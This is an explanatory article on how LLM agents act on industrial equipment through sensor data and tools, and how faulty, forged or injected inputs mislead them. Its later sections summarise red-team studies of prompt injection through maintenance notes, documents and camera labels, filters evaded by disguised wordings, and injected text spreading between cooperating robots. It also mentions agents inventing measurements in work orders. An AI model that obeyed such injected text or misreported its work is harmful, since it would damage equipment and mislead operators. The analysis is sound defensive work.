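# Governing AI agents that act on sensor data in industrial and other physical systems

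## How does an AI agent come to act on physical equipment?

In a cyber-physical system, networked software senses and changes a physical process. Examples include a city's water network, a bottling line, a power grid and the air conditioning of a large office block. The term overlaps with "Internet of Things" (IoT), and people sometimes use the two interchangeably, according to *cyber-physical systems CPS* (2016), a reference page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

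Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles invoices and payroll. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) notes that logic running in OT directly affects the physical world. For example, a bug in a pump controller can burst a pipe. Many of the differences between OT and IT come from this direct effect.

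An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent also has outside data sources, a memory and some procedure for planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries. Most people know agents from programming and office work, but engineers have begun to use them on machinery too. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents adjust a working air-drying plant in South Korea.

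### The layers of a plant

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor) makes the correction, and the cycle repeats. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers often nest loops, so that one loop supplies the setpoint of another.

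In many machines the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed, fast cycle. It runs a program that an engineer wrote for that machine. Supervisory systems above the PLCs collect data from many controllers, show it to operators on screens and send back commands such as "start", "stop" or a new setpoint, as IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains.

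Engineers use the Purdue model to sort a plant's devices and networks into levels. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner bodies used the model to map where AI tends to appear.

| Level | What sits there | Typical place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for predictive models |
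| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory control software | Models that flag early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site systems | Production management software, databases of past readings | Prediction of maintenance needs, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | LLMs and agents that speed up business processes |

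In this scheme, predictive models typically run on levels 0 to 3 and LLMs on levels 4 and 5, possibly using data that the plant has exported. A predictive model turns readings into a number or a category, such as the days left before a bearing fails. Someone else has to act on that result, so the model itself does nothing to the machine. The same is true of an LLM that only reads exported data.

An LLM can affect equipment once someone gives it write access, meaning permission to change something, such as a setpoint or an order, and not just read it. The level the model runs on then matters less than the levels its tools can reach. An agent on the business network with a single tool that writes to a PLC is, for practical purposes, acting on level 1.

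Researchers have tried LLMs at several levels of the control stack. *From Detection to Action* (2026) gives examples ranging from a 2023 experiment in which an LLM read a building's sensors and adjusted the thermostat or fan at each time step, to designs in which the model issues scheduling decisions for a whole production line.

### One pump, four actions

In a factory, for example, a pump might circulate cooling water. Its shaft turns in bearings that shake when worn, so a vibration sensor sits on the bearing housing. An IoT gateway forwards the sensor's readings to a database. Gateways collect sensor readings and pass data, and sometimes commands, between equipment and other networks. A PLC sets the pump's speed. On the business side, a maintenance system holds equipment records and issues work orders to technicians, and an ERP (enterprise resource planning) system records and triggers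 purchases, stock movements, production orders and payments.

The agent connects to all of these. It can read the database and take four actions: open a work order, buy a bearing, slow the pump or stop it.

The pump is invented, but researchers are building systems much like it. The closest is *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test environment from IBM with 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air handlers, 53 records of how parts fail, and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years of maintenance. Agents there look up readings, match them to failure modes and generate work orders. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, covers maintenance agents that diagnose faults from vibration and sound, then draw up a repair schedule and coordinate the stock of spare parts.

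Suppose the pump's vibration normally sits near 2 millimetres per second and one morning climbs to 6. The reading then travels like this:

1. The sensor turns the shaking into an electrical signal. A transmitter filters out noise, amplifies the signal and scales it to a standard form.
2. The gateway picks up the value and sends it to the database with a timestamp and the name of the measuring point. At Joo and Kim's plant a server logs every point about every 15 seconds, so an agent that reads such a log works from snapshots.
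3. A trigger starts the agent. The designer chose the condition beforehand, say "vibration above 5 for ten minutes". Ordinary software puts together a text for the model: the alert, the standing instructions ("keep the cooling pumps available") and a description of each tool.
4. The model asks for more. It might request last month's readings, get them back as text, and then request the pump's past work orders. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, call this a cycle of thought, action and observation. In their system the "action" is a piece of Python code that the agent writes and runs on the spot.
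5. The model settles on a step and produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters: `set_pump_speed(pump="CW-2", rpm=1200)`. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, every tool has a name and a definition of the parameters it expects, and the model can invoke it automatically on the strength of what it has read.
6. Up to this point the model has only produced text. Software outside the model receives the call and, if nothing blocks it, executes it. The request goes through the gateway to the PLC, which stores 1,200 revolutions per minute as the new setpoint. Within a cycle or so the PLC passes the new value to the motor drive, and the pump slows.

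Slowing the pump reduces its pressure and power proportionally more than its speed. Engineers estimate the effects with the pump affinity laws: flow changes roughly in proportion to speed, pressure with its square and power with its cube. If the pump was running at 1,500 revolutions per minute, the new speed is 80% of the old one, so flow falls by about a fifth, pressure by more than a third (0.8² = 0.64) and power by nearly half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). This puts less strain on the bearing, but whatever the water was cooling gets warmer.

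### Direct and indirect action

Slowing or stopping the pump is direct action because the command reaches the machine through the PLC without a person having to do anything. Opening a work order or buying a bearing is indirect action because the agent changes a record, which people or business processes then turn into a physical result.

NIST's guide contains a good reason to treat an agent's indirect actions, such as issuing a work order, as actions on physical equipment rather than as office work. In some monitoring systems, the sensors have no connection to any actuator. A door sensor reports a forced door and a guard goes to look, or a thermometer in a server room reads high and someone in the control room turns on the spare air conditioner. NIST counts these systems as operational technology (OT) with a human in the loop, because their likely purpose is to get a physical condition dealt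 with. A technician carrying out a work order has the same role as the guard.

The agent's errors also have physical effects. The work orders that Zhou and Patel studied record the problem, the equipment concerned, a priority and the estimated and actual hours of labour. If an order names the wrong pump, a technician strips down a healthy machine while the worn one keeps running. A bearing that will fail within three weeks may not be replaced in time if the order's priority is too low. An order can also look correct but be unnecessary. Replacing a bearing means shutting the pump down, so a needless replacement causes the kind of outage the agent was meant to prevent.

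Purchasing mistakes take longer to cause harm. If an agent reserves the last bearing in the storeroom for a pump that doesn't need it, none is left for the next pump that does. If the agent orders the wrong part number, the bearing may not fit or, worse, may fit and fail early. CISA's guidance includes a fictional business case for AI-based generator maintenance. The only risk it lists there, that the owner replaces equipment too soon, is also indirect.

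Indirect action leaves more time to catch a mistake. Hours or days pass before a technician arrives, and a technician who finds a cool, quiet bearing can question the order. Nobody checks a setpoint change before it reaches the motor. But whether an action is direct or indirect is a poor guide to how bad the outcome can be. Trimming the pump's speed by 2% is direct, yet it is trivial and the agent can undo it in a minute. A missing bearing for a pump without a standby might idle the factory for days. Stopping the pump is not automatically the cautious choice either, because it saves the bearing but cuts off the cooling water.

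### How the agent differs from an ordinary control loop

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) have slowed and stopped pumps for decades. An AI agent with the same powers differs from them in at least four ways.

A conventional PLC program does the same thing whenever its inputs and internal state are the same, but an LLM agent's output can vary. LLM engineers usually build in some randomness, as CISA points out, so the same alert might produce a work order on Monday and a slowdown on Tuesday. Operators can reduce this randomness. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had LLMs propose setpoints for a simulated distillation column. With one model at a low-randomness setting, ten runs of a baseline scenario gave the same control error to seven significant figures, while performance dropped sharply at higher settings. But settings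 don't always take effect. When Rosenthal switched off step-by-step reasoning for another model, the hosting company's software didn't apply the setting.

A control loop holds one quantity using one formula, whereas an AI agent gets a goal such as "minimise downtime" and works out the steps itself. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, separates "thin" autonomy, where software picks among options within a fixed protocol, from "thick" autonomy, where it partly makes up the protocol as it goes. Earlier factory agents were thin, and their designers largely solved the safety problem by restricting what the protocol allowed. Zhang argues that this solution does not carry over to thick agents. That seems too strong for the pump, where a list of four tools restricts the agent a good deal. But the list does not restrict the order or timing of the agent's actions, how often it repeats them, or its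 reasons for taking them.

A PLC reads a number from a known address, while an AI agent reads that number along with equipment names, manuals and technicians' notes in old work orders. Zhou and Patel found these notes unlabelled, full of jargon and sometimes incomplete. Much of the agent's value comes from using such text, since "same noise as last spring, tightened coupling" may be the most useful information anyone has about a pump. But a badly worded note can also change what happens to a machine, which was never true with a control loop.

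Language models also respond much more slowly than industrial controllers. In tests of a controller with a 10-millisecond deadline, *AMORT-V1* (2026) records no response longer than 317 microseconds. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1-sol play computer games, and it took about 19 seconds per response, or 1,900 of that controller's deadlines. When the games paused for its answers, GPT-6.1-sol beat a faster, simpler decision model in five of six games, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 against the simpler model's 13.5. In *RoboThink* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each working alone, took a median of more than two minutes to complete a robot task successfully, and they completed almost none within a one-minute limit.

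How much the delay matters depends on the fault. Bearing wear usually develops over days or weeks, so a 19-second delay hardly matters, but if the shaft seizes, the agent will detect it only afterwards. Designers therefore tend to leave the fast control loops alone and put the agent in a layer above them. Rosenthal's models proposed a new setpoint every five minutes to an unchanged conventional control layer. The main model reached new operating targets with less error than a standard industrial controller, but when something disturbed the column, its accumulated error was about ten times as large.

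*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write and test the control program, which then runs the equipment under fixed rules. If the program uses an AI output, the rules set how long it waits for that output and what it does if the output is late or invalid.

### What operators hope to gain

Much of the appeal of AI agents is that they can bring together data from separate systems. Maintenance engineers have sensor data in one place, failure records in another and work orders in a third, and Patel and colleagues describe how hard it is to combine them in time to act. An agent can read all three and propose a repair before a pump fails. Zhou and Patel add that agents can save on staff, because an engineer can ask a question in plain English instead of waiting for a data scientist.

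Firm figures are scarcer. In CISA's made-up generator case, the owner's targets are 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but nobody has measured such results. Zhang cites a Chinese government plan for 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. Zhang also cites a survey in which 75% of industrial agent systems were at technology readiness levels 4 to 6, roughly from laboratory validation to a demonstrated prototype. Only 9.1% had evidence oriented towards deployment.

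## How do faulty or misread sensor data lead to wrong actions?

An agent can judge a machine's condition only from data. If a reading is false or misinterpreted, the agent may stop a healthy machine or leave a failing one running, even if every later step is correct. Forged readings can cause these errors, but so can ordinary wear, bad wiring and careless labelling.

### Sensors that drift, stick or fail

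A sensor drifts when its error grows slowly. The pump's vibration sensor might read 0.1 millimetres per second too high in January and 3 too high by June, so that a good bearing appears to be wearing out. Drift is hard to spot because real wear develops at about the same pace. A stuck sensor repeats one value, say 2.1 all week, while the bearing breaks up. A dead sensor often shows zero or the top of its scale, which is easier to catch. A running pump always shakes a little, so a reading of exactly zero means either the sensor or the pump has stopped.

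In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) measured how often sensor drift changes a controller's decisions. The test simulated 20 building zones over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller boosted a zone's ventilation if the carbon dioxide reading had reached 1,000 parts per million. A reference controller followed the same rule but used the true level. With ordinary drift, 2.59% of the two controllers' decisions differed, about half of them needless boosts and half missed ones. With eight times the drift, 7% differed. Yet air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

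This is probably because drift mostly changes a decision when the true level is already close to 1,000, where 15 minutes of extra ventilation makes little difference either way. That is reassuring for fans, though only in simulation, since Saad Saoud did not calibrate the model to a real building. It is much less reassuring for the pump, where a single needless stop can be expensive. The simulated drift also moved up and down at random, so errors in the two directions roughly offset each other, whereas a sensor that always reads high pushes every error the same way.

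Faulty sensors also have to be distinguished from faulty machines. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) proposes using an LLM for this in plants that process material from one roll to another. After statistical methods detect that performance has moved away from normal, the LLM weighs possible causes, including bearing wear, belt slippage, sensor drift and a change in the material, and assigns a confidence to each. But Nguyen and Truong (2026), in *Agentic4PDM*, warn that models left to interpret signals freely may overstate weak or conflicting results. An output such as "80% bearing wear" is the model's own estimate, and it isn't guaranteed to be right 80% of the time.

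### Stale, missing and mislabelled readings

Suppose the gateway loses its connection at two in the morning. The database still returns the last value it received, 2.1. If the agent's tool returns only the number, the agent cannot detect at eight o'clock that the reading is six hours old.

How software handles a missing reading matters. Filling the gap with zero would make a failing pump look normal. Saad Saoud's simulation marked gaps as missing, and its simplest controller continued its previous action until a valid reading arrived. Under that rule, the pump would run at its previous speed for the whole outage.

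Mismatched units can cause errors even when the sensor works properly. A vibration of 6 millimetres per second is about 0.24 inches per second, so if a technician installs a new gateway that reports inches, an alarm still set at 5 will miss it. False alarms are also easy to cause, because some instruments report the peak of a vibration and others its root-mean-square average. For a simple sine wave, the peak is 1.41 times the average, so a harmless average of 4 is reported as a peak of 5.7 and sets off the alarm.

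If a sensor is mislabeled, an agent can diagnose a fault correctly but act on the wrong machine. For example, if someone swaps two sensor cables during a repair, readings from pump CW-2 appear under CW-3, and the agent slows CW-3 in response to a fault in CW-2. A PLC would make the same mistake, but engineers usually check its connections one by one before they start the equipment, whereas an agent picks up many of its labels while it is operating.

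The agent must also know what an abnormal reading means. Plants keep tables, called failure modes and effects analyses, that link each kind of equipment failure to the sensor readings it disturbs. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) tests whether language models can make these links correctly, because a wrong one may mislead maintenance staff or operators. An agent that attributes the pump's vibration to the bearing when the real cause is a loose coupling will buy an unnecessary replacement bearing.

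### Changed processes and invented values

A model can also make errors when every sensor is accurate. "Model drift" is the loss of accuracy over time as a model receives data that its training data did not represent, and CISA notes that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. If a plant fits a larger impeller to a pump, for example, the pump's normal vibration might rise from 2 to 3.5. A model trained on data from before the change will classify the increase as wear. Recalibrating the sensor won't correct this error because the readings are already accurate.

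Outdated assumptions can remain in the predictive model that scores an agent's readings, the thresholds in its trigger, and its written instructions. Someone who updates one may forget the others. The operator also can't count on an LLM to adjust by itself. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025), LLMs that detected faults directly from sensor data often struggled to calibrate their predictions as faults recurred. They did best when given summary statistics instead of raw readings, but a summary such as a daily average can hide a ten-minute spike.

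Language models can also make data up. CISA lists this among the risks of AI in OT and concludes that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. If a request for the pump's bearing temperature last week timed out, the agent might still write in its work order that the temperature was normal at 48°C. An invented value is worse than a blank, which might prompt someone to check. One defence is to have ordinary software copy each measurement, with its time and sensor name, from the database into the work order, so that the model never writes a measurement itself.

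### When the agent's action changes the reading

Slowing the pump usually changes its vibration. Suppose the agent cuts the speed from 1,500 to 1,200 revolutions per minute and the vibration reading falls from 6 to 4. The bearing is as worn as before, but the agent takes the lower reading for a recovery and restores the speed. The reading goes back to 6, and the agent slows the pump again. The agent might instead close the work order as solved, a mistake that is harder to notice and probably worse.

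Conventional control loops can hide sensor faults too. If a thermometer in the cooling loop reads three degrees low, the controller holds the reading at its setpoint of 20°C while the water is really at 23°C. An agent that looks at the log will see a temperature exactly on target. Saad Saoud cites research on heating and ventilation systems in which control loops mask sensor faults this way.

Delay makes these cycles harder to control. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, add up the delays from sensing, reasoning and calling tools, and work out how often an agent can safely change its mind. Take an agent that switches between control strategies, each of them stable on its own. While one strategy stays in force, a disturbance dies away at a rate γ. Each switch can enlarge the disturbance by up to a factor ν. A total delay of τ weakens the decay to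 γ − βτ, where β measures how much the process suffers from delay. The disturbance is sure to shrink overall if the average time between switches is longer than

ln ν / (γ − βτ)

With invented values of ν = 2 and γ = 0.1 per minute for the pump, the agent should wait about 7 minutes between switches if there is no delay, or about 14 if delay halves the rate of decay. In Eslami and Yu's simulation, the formula gave a wait of 1.30 seconds without delay. The simulated system became unstable when the wait was below about 1.2 seconds, so the formula was slightly cautious. They acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish when a language model makes the decisions.

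Even without knowing the constants, designers can impose a minimum wait between changes or use hysteresis, which means setting separate thresholds for acting and for reversing the action. If the agent slows the pump above 5 but restores the speed only below 3, the reading of 4 no longer sets off the cycle. Designers can also keep the LLM out of the control loop. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* cites a 2026 water tank experiment in which an LLM performed much better when it tuned a conventional controller than when it controlled the tank directly.

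### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Even a good sensor, correctly labelled and read, produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose a pump develops a fault on 1 day in 1,000, and its monitoring detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy days. Over 100,000 pump-days, the monitoring catches 95 of the 100 faults and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 healthy days. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 8.7%, are real.

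A plant with 200 such pumps gets about two false alarms a day and a real one about every five days. If the agent opens a work order for every alarm, technicians make roughly ten wasted trips for each useful one. If it stops the pump for every alarm, the plant has about two needless stoppages a day. CISA warns that false alarms cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, and it advises owners to compare the false positives they expect with the base rate of true positives.

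The 1% here is a daily rate. An agent that checked the log every 15 seconds, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would raise about 58 false alarms per pump per day. The roll-to-roll design flags performance more than two standard deviations from its baseline. If it tracked a single measure with normally distributed scatter, it would flag about 5% of healthy readings and depend entirely on the LLM's diagnosis to recognize them as false alarms.

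A second sensor helps if its errors are independent of the first's, because each alarm then multiplies the odds of a fault. Before any alarm, those odds are 1 to 999. An alarm is 95 times as likely on a faulty day as on a healthy one (0.95 ÷ 0.01), so one alarm raises the odds to 95 to 999. If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds become 9,025 to 999, or about 9 to 1. But an agent that acts only when both sensors raise an alarm misses just under 10% of faults instead of 5%, because both sensors catch the same fault only about 90% of the time (0.95²).

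| The agent acts when | Faults detected | Alarms that are real | False alarms per day, 200 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alarms | 95% | 8.7% | 2.0 |
| Either of two alarms | 99.8% | 4.8% | 4.0 |
| Both of two alarm | 90% | 90% | 0.02 |
| At least two of three alarm | 99.3% | 77% | 0.06 |

Every row with more than one sensor assumes that the sensors fail independently, so three sensors may be a worse bargain than they look, even for a plant that can afford them. In a real plant, sensors often share a gateway, a power supply or a mounting bracket. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a gateway that corrupts both signals at once. If an alarm requires both of two sensors, the share of alarms that are real then drops from 90% to about 46%, and a false work order turns up every five days instead of every fifty. If the same gateway serves the whole pump hall, the false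 alarms will also tend to come together, which looks much like an emergency.

Shared parts can also hide faults, since a dead power supply disables both sensors. An agent may learn something by analyzing the same vibration signal in a second way, such as plotting its frequencies, but it is still relying on one sensor. If the signal is false, both analyses will be too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software acted on false readings from a sensor. The crashes killed 189 people off Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia, according to *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, a page by the US accident investigator, the NTSB. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), did not use a language model. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal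 stabiliser on the tail to lower the aircraft's nose.

Indonesian investigators traced the first crash to a repair. The day before the accident, an engineer replaced the left angle sensor. The old one had a wiring fault that the aircraft's computers could detect, so the captain's display had marked speed and altitude as unavailable. The replacement's fault was more dangerous. Its signal looked normal but was about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor a year earlier. The engineer did not record the values from the installation test, and the investigators could not establish whether the test was done properly.

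The aircraft had another angle sensor on its right side, but MCAS used only one sensor per flight, and on the accident flight it used the left one. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain corrected with the electric trim switch. Each correction reset MCAS, which could then push again after five seconds. A different crew had met the same fault on the previous flight. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, they cut off the stabiliser's electric trim and regained control, but the accident crew never cut off the trim.

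Boeing had judged one sensor acceptable partly because it expected pilots to respond correctly within three seconds. On that assumption, it put an unwanted activation in a hazard class that required neither a second sensor nor the more rigorous failure analysis. But the crew faced several alerts at once, which obscured the cause. The alert that might have helped most, a message that the two angle sensors disagreed, did not appear because a software error had tied it to an optional display. Only about 20% of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air was not among them.

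In its later review, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond quickly consider how all the alerts in a cockpit affect that response.

The reasoning that led to MCAS's single sensor could also lead a company to connect the pump's agent to one vibration sensor, expecting a technician to catch any mistake. The design's safety then depends on a guess about what the technician will notice, and when. The MCAS case also shows that better reasoning by the software is only a partial answer, because the system did what its designers had specified with the reading it received.

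MCAS left the pilots seconds to react, while a worn bearing usually leaves days. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a pump can usually be stopped for inspection, although the cooling it provides may be hard to do without. An agent can also use more information than MCAS could. It could check the bearing's temperature, or read in the maintenance log that someone replaced the sensor yesterday, which ought to count as a reason to doubt a sudden change in the readings. But the log only helps if people record what happened. The crew that flew the evening before the crash left both the continuous stall warning and their use of the cut-off switches out of their log entry.

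### Checks on the data

The simplest defence is a plausibility check, which rejects values that cannot be right. Saad Saoud's "fault-aware" controller discarded carbon dioxide readings outside 380 to 5,000 parts per million and any jump of more than 800 from the last valid reading. A similar check on the pump could also reject a signal that hasn't changed for an hour. Slow drift passes these tests, and a strict jump test can discard the genuine jump in vibration when a bearing breaks. It is safer to treat a rejected jump as a reason to inspect the pump than to discard it silently.

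Data cleaning can also make decisions worse. Saad Saoud tried replacing each reading with the median of the last three, a standard way of removing noise. Disagreement with the reference controller rose from 2.59% to 6.31%, with no meaningful gain in air quality or comfort. This is probably because the median of three readings taken 15 minutes apart responds late to a real change. The full fault-aware controller used the same filter and had the same problem. Engineers who add a filter to an agent's data should therefore test how it affects the agent's decisions, not just whether it smooths the data.

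Timestamps and quality flags help with stale and missing readings. OPC UA, a common industrial data standard, lets each value carry a time and a status of good, uncertain or bad, but an export or tool that passes on only the number drops both. Flags also cover only the faults that a device can detect in itself. Lion Air's old sensor produced the equivalent of a "bad" flag, while its miscalibrated replacement would have reported "good" throughout the flight.

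Redundant sensors can catch that kind of error, especially if they measure different things. Two vibration sensors on the same housing will both respond to a shaking pipe nearby. Bearing temperature and motor current respond to wear through other physical effects, so the same disturbance is less likely to affect them too. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sources such as temperature, voltage and their own senses. A technician can feel the housing directly, so a faulty data gateway would not affect that check.

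Physical laws provide a further check without extra hardware. By the affinity laws, a pump slowed to 80% of its speed should draw about half its former power. If the log shows the lower speed but unchanged power, at least one of those readings is probably wrong, or the pump never received the command. Similarly, cooling water removes heat at a rate equal to its mass flow times its specific heat times its temperature rise, so a flow of 20 kilograms per second that warms by 5°C removes about 420 kilowatts. If the machines it cools give off only 200 kilowatts, a sensor is wrong or mislabelled. Engineers can extend such checks into a full simulation of the plant and test an agent's proposed actions there first. *From Detection to Action* uses this approach but acknowledges that the simulation can validate actions only against faults already modelled.

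Each of these checks needs a rule for what happens when the data fail it. CISA asks owners to set thresholds at which a plant falls back from AI to its conventional controls. In Nguyen and Truong's system, LLM agents compare each signal with labelled examples of every candidate fault and propose further measurements, while a separate controller governs the use of evidence and records the investigation. This design improved fault classification on bearing and motor data, and on an unfiltered test set from an industrial customer.

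Boeing's fix for MCAS follows the same logic. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists new flight control software and a working disagreement alert among the changes the agency required. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* reports that MCAS now disregards the angle readings if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and that it can push the nose down only once per event. The 21-degree error would have exceeded that limit immediately. With two sensors, the software can't determine which one is wrong, so the best it can do is ignore both.

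Refusing to act is also risky for the pump, because the bearing may be failing even when the data are poor. Whether the agent should act on doubtful readings depends on the action. It can still open a work order to inspect the sensor and the bearing, since the worst outcome is a wasted trip. It has much less reason to buy a part or change the pump's speed. Stopping the pump because of those readings would be hard to justify unless the plant's engineers have decided in advance that stopping it is safer.

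## How can an attacker steer an agent through sensor data or connected tools?

Anyone who can change any of the data the pump's agent receives has some influence over what it does, without having to break into the agent or its model. All the agent's information about the plant comes from outside sources, such as vibration readings from a gateway, repair history from the maintenance system and bearing prices from a supplier. Accidental sensor errors come at random, but an attacker can choose the pump, the moment and the direction of the error, and keep it small enough to pass for wear.

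### Forged measurements

False data injection means feeding a system forged or altered measurements so that it acts on a false picture of the process. Conventional controllers are also vulnerable to it. An agent adds a step, because ordinary software turns each measurement into words for the model. If the gateway reports 2.1, a template might produce "Pump CW-2: vibration 2.1 mm/s, normal". If an attacker changes the number to 6, the same template produces "Pump CW-2: vibration 6.0 mm/s, above alarm limit".

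The operator's own software wrote that second sentence, which contains no instruction, but the agent may still stop a healthy pump because of it. An attacker could also freeze the reading to hide a real fault.

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested this kind of forgery on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot's laser scanner measures distance in 360 directions. Software groups the readings into eight sectors, takes the shortest distance in each and writes a description of which sectors are clear. The model reads the description and answers with a move, such as "forward", "turn left" or "stop". Dorzhiev sent forged scans into the robot's internal message system ten times a second. With a false obstacle 0.3 metres ahead, the model turned the robot left. It stopped the robot when false obstacles appeared all around, and also when seven sectors looked blocked but the way ahead was clear. Each forgery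 worked in 30 out of 30 runs on the one model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Ninety successes in ninety runs is roughly what one should expect, because the model mostly gave a reasonable answer to the description it received. A simple obstacle-avoidance program would probably have done much the same. As Dorzhiev acknowledges, the result mainly shows that nothing in the system compared the scan with other evidence. An attacker who could forge scans on this robot could also have sent commands directly to the wheels, since the message system authenticated neither scans nor commands.

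Forging the scan helps an attacker avoid detection because the commands still come from the legitimate controller, and the log shows an obstacle followed by a sensible reaction. A monitor that only checks whether each command came from the controller would not detect the attack. At the plant, the log would show high vibration and then a shutdown, so an investigator would probably start by inspecting the bearing.

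Dorzhiev also built a filter for malicious instructions. It inspects text that arrives through the robot's camera and microphone, but the scan description bypasses it and enters the context that the model receives with every request. Applying the filter there would not help much, because a false report of an obstacle contains no instruction to detect. A model that never obeyed a hidden instruction would still be wrong about the pump, so false data injection needs different defences from prompt injection.

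### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection happens when an AI model follows instructions in text or other data that it was supposed to treat only as content. The model receives its standing instructions, the alert and the old repair notes as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data. For the pump's agent, the malicious text could be in a technician's note, a device name, a manual, a supplier's offer or a label that a camera photographs.

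In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested malicious text on six kinds of industrial document, including work orders that a model writes from sensor logs and technicians' notes. They gave five language models invented source documents and put the malicious text either inside the document or at the end of the prompt. The attack worked in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. It worked 57% of the time when the text was inside the document, which is the more likely route in a plant.

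The attacks succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials against three small open models, 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against a Claude Sonnet model. Success also depended on what the attacker was trying to do. For maintenance work orders, attempts to make the model leave something out succeeded 27% of the time, while attempts to replace a true fact with a false one succeeded 97% of the time. Across all six kinds of document, blunt orders to override its instructions never worked on the Claude model, but attempts to replace a true fact with a false one succeeded in 45% of trials.

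Watson and colleagues suggest that this is because a request to correct a fact looks like normal work. That is plausible, and it makes prompt injection harder to distinguish from false data. Suppose a maintenance note reads "CW-2 sensor 3 too high since Tuesday". The agent should allow for the error if the note is true, but a false note would hide a failing bearing, and no filter can detect that from the wording.

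These percentages need some caution because Watson and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a known marker appeared in the output, and nobody had to review or carry out the work orders. Newer and larger models probably resist attacks better than the small ones tested, but a plant that wants to keep its data on site may well choose a small model.

Text in camera images can steer an agent in the same way. Dorzhiev's robot reads labels on objects, and the attack text was meant to send it to zone B instead of zone A. The attack succeeded in 83.5% of runs across three wordings and five models, with 100 runs of each combination. Two models resisted the bluntest wording in every run but followed the other two wordings in every run.

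The filter blocked every attack that used a known wording. When Dorzhiev disguised the attack in 19 ways, 58 of 570 attempts (10.2%) got through, all from two of the disguises. But much of the filter's success came from a rule that blocked any message naming both zones. Genuine work orders often name two pumps, so a similar rule in a plant would block ordinary work. Dorzhiev recorded no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but each of those named a single zone. Even without that limitation, zero in 20 is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

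### When agents share what they read

An industrial plant might use one agent for diagnosis and another for purchasing. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested whether text planted in front of one robot affects its teammates. In 252 simulated runs, GPT-4o-mini directed up to three robots in a kitchen. In the team tests, their job was to put food in the fridge, and the planted text was meant to make them break a mug and an egg.

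Wording also mattered here. A lone robot broke a fifth of its targets on average when it came across a plain order to break the objects, but 70% when it came across a notice claiming that they were contaminated.

In the default design, a single call to the model chose every robot's action, so the model processed all their observations together. Text in the first robot's observations led the second robot to join in on all five runs, but text in the second robot's observations never affected the first. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to prompt order, arguing that the model chooses the first robot's action before it processes the second robot's text. That explanation is doubtful, because a language model normally processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, but the pattern may still be real.

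In 13 of 30 runs in which a robot team was attacked, the robots completed their job but also broke the objects. A supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack in those runs.

Giving each robot its own call to the model cut the spread from three runs in five to none. That difference could be chance, but the benefit is probably real, because an earlier batch with the shared design had shown spread in all five runs. Separate calls gave only partial protection because the robots still shared a memory. A message that presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food entered that memory, and in one run out of five the second robot broke the egg. In a plant, a false diagnosis could reach the purchasing agent through a shared log in the same way.

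### Compromised gateways and tools

An attacker who takes over a gateway can alter every reading that passes through it. If the gateway also carries commands, the attacker can send those too.

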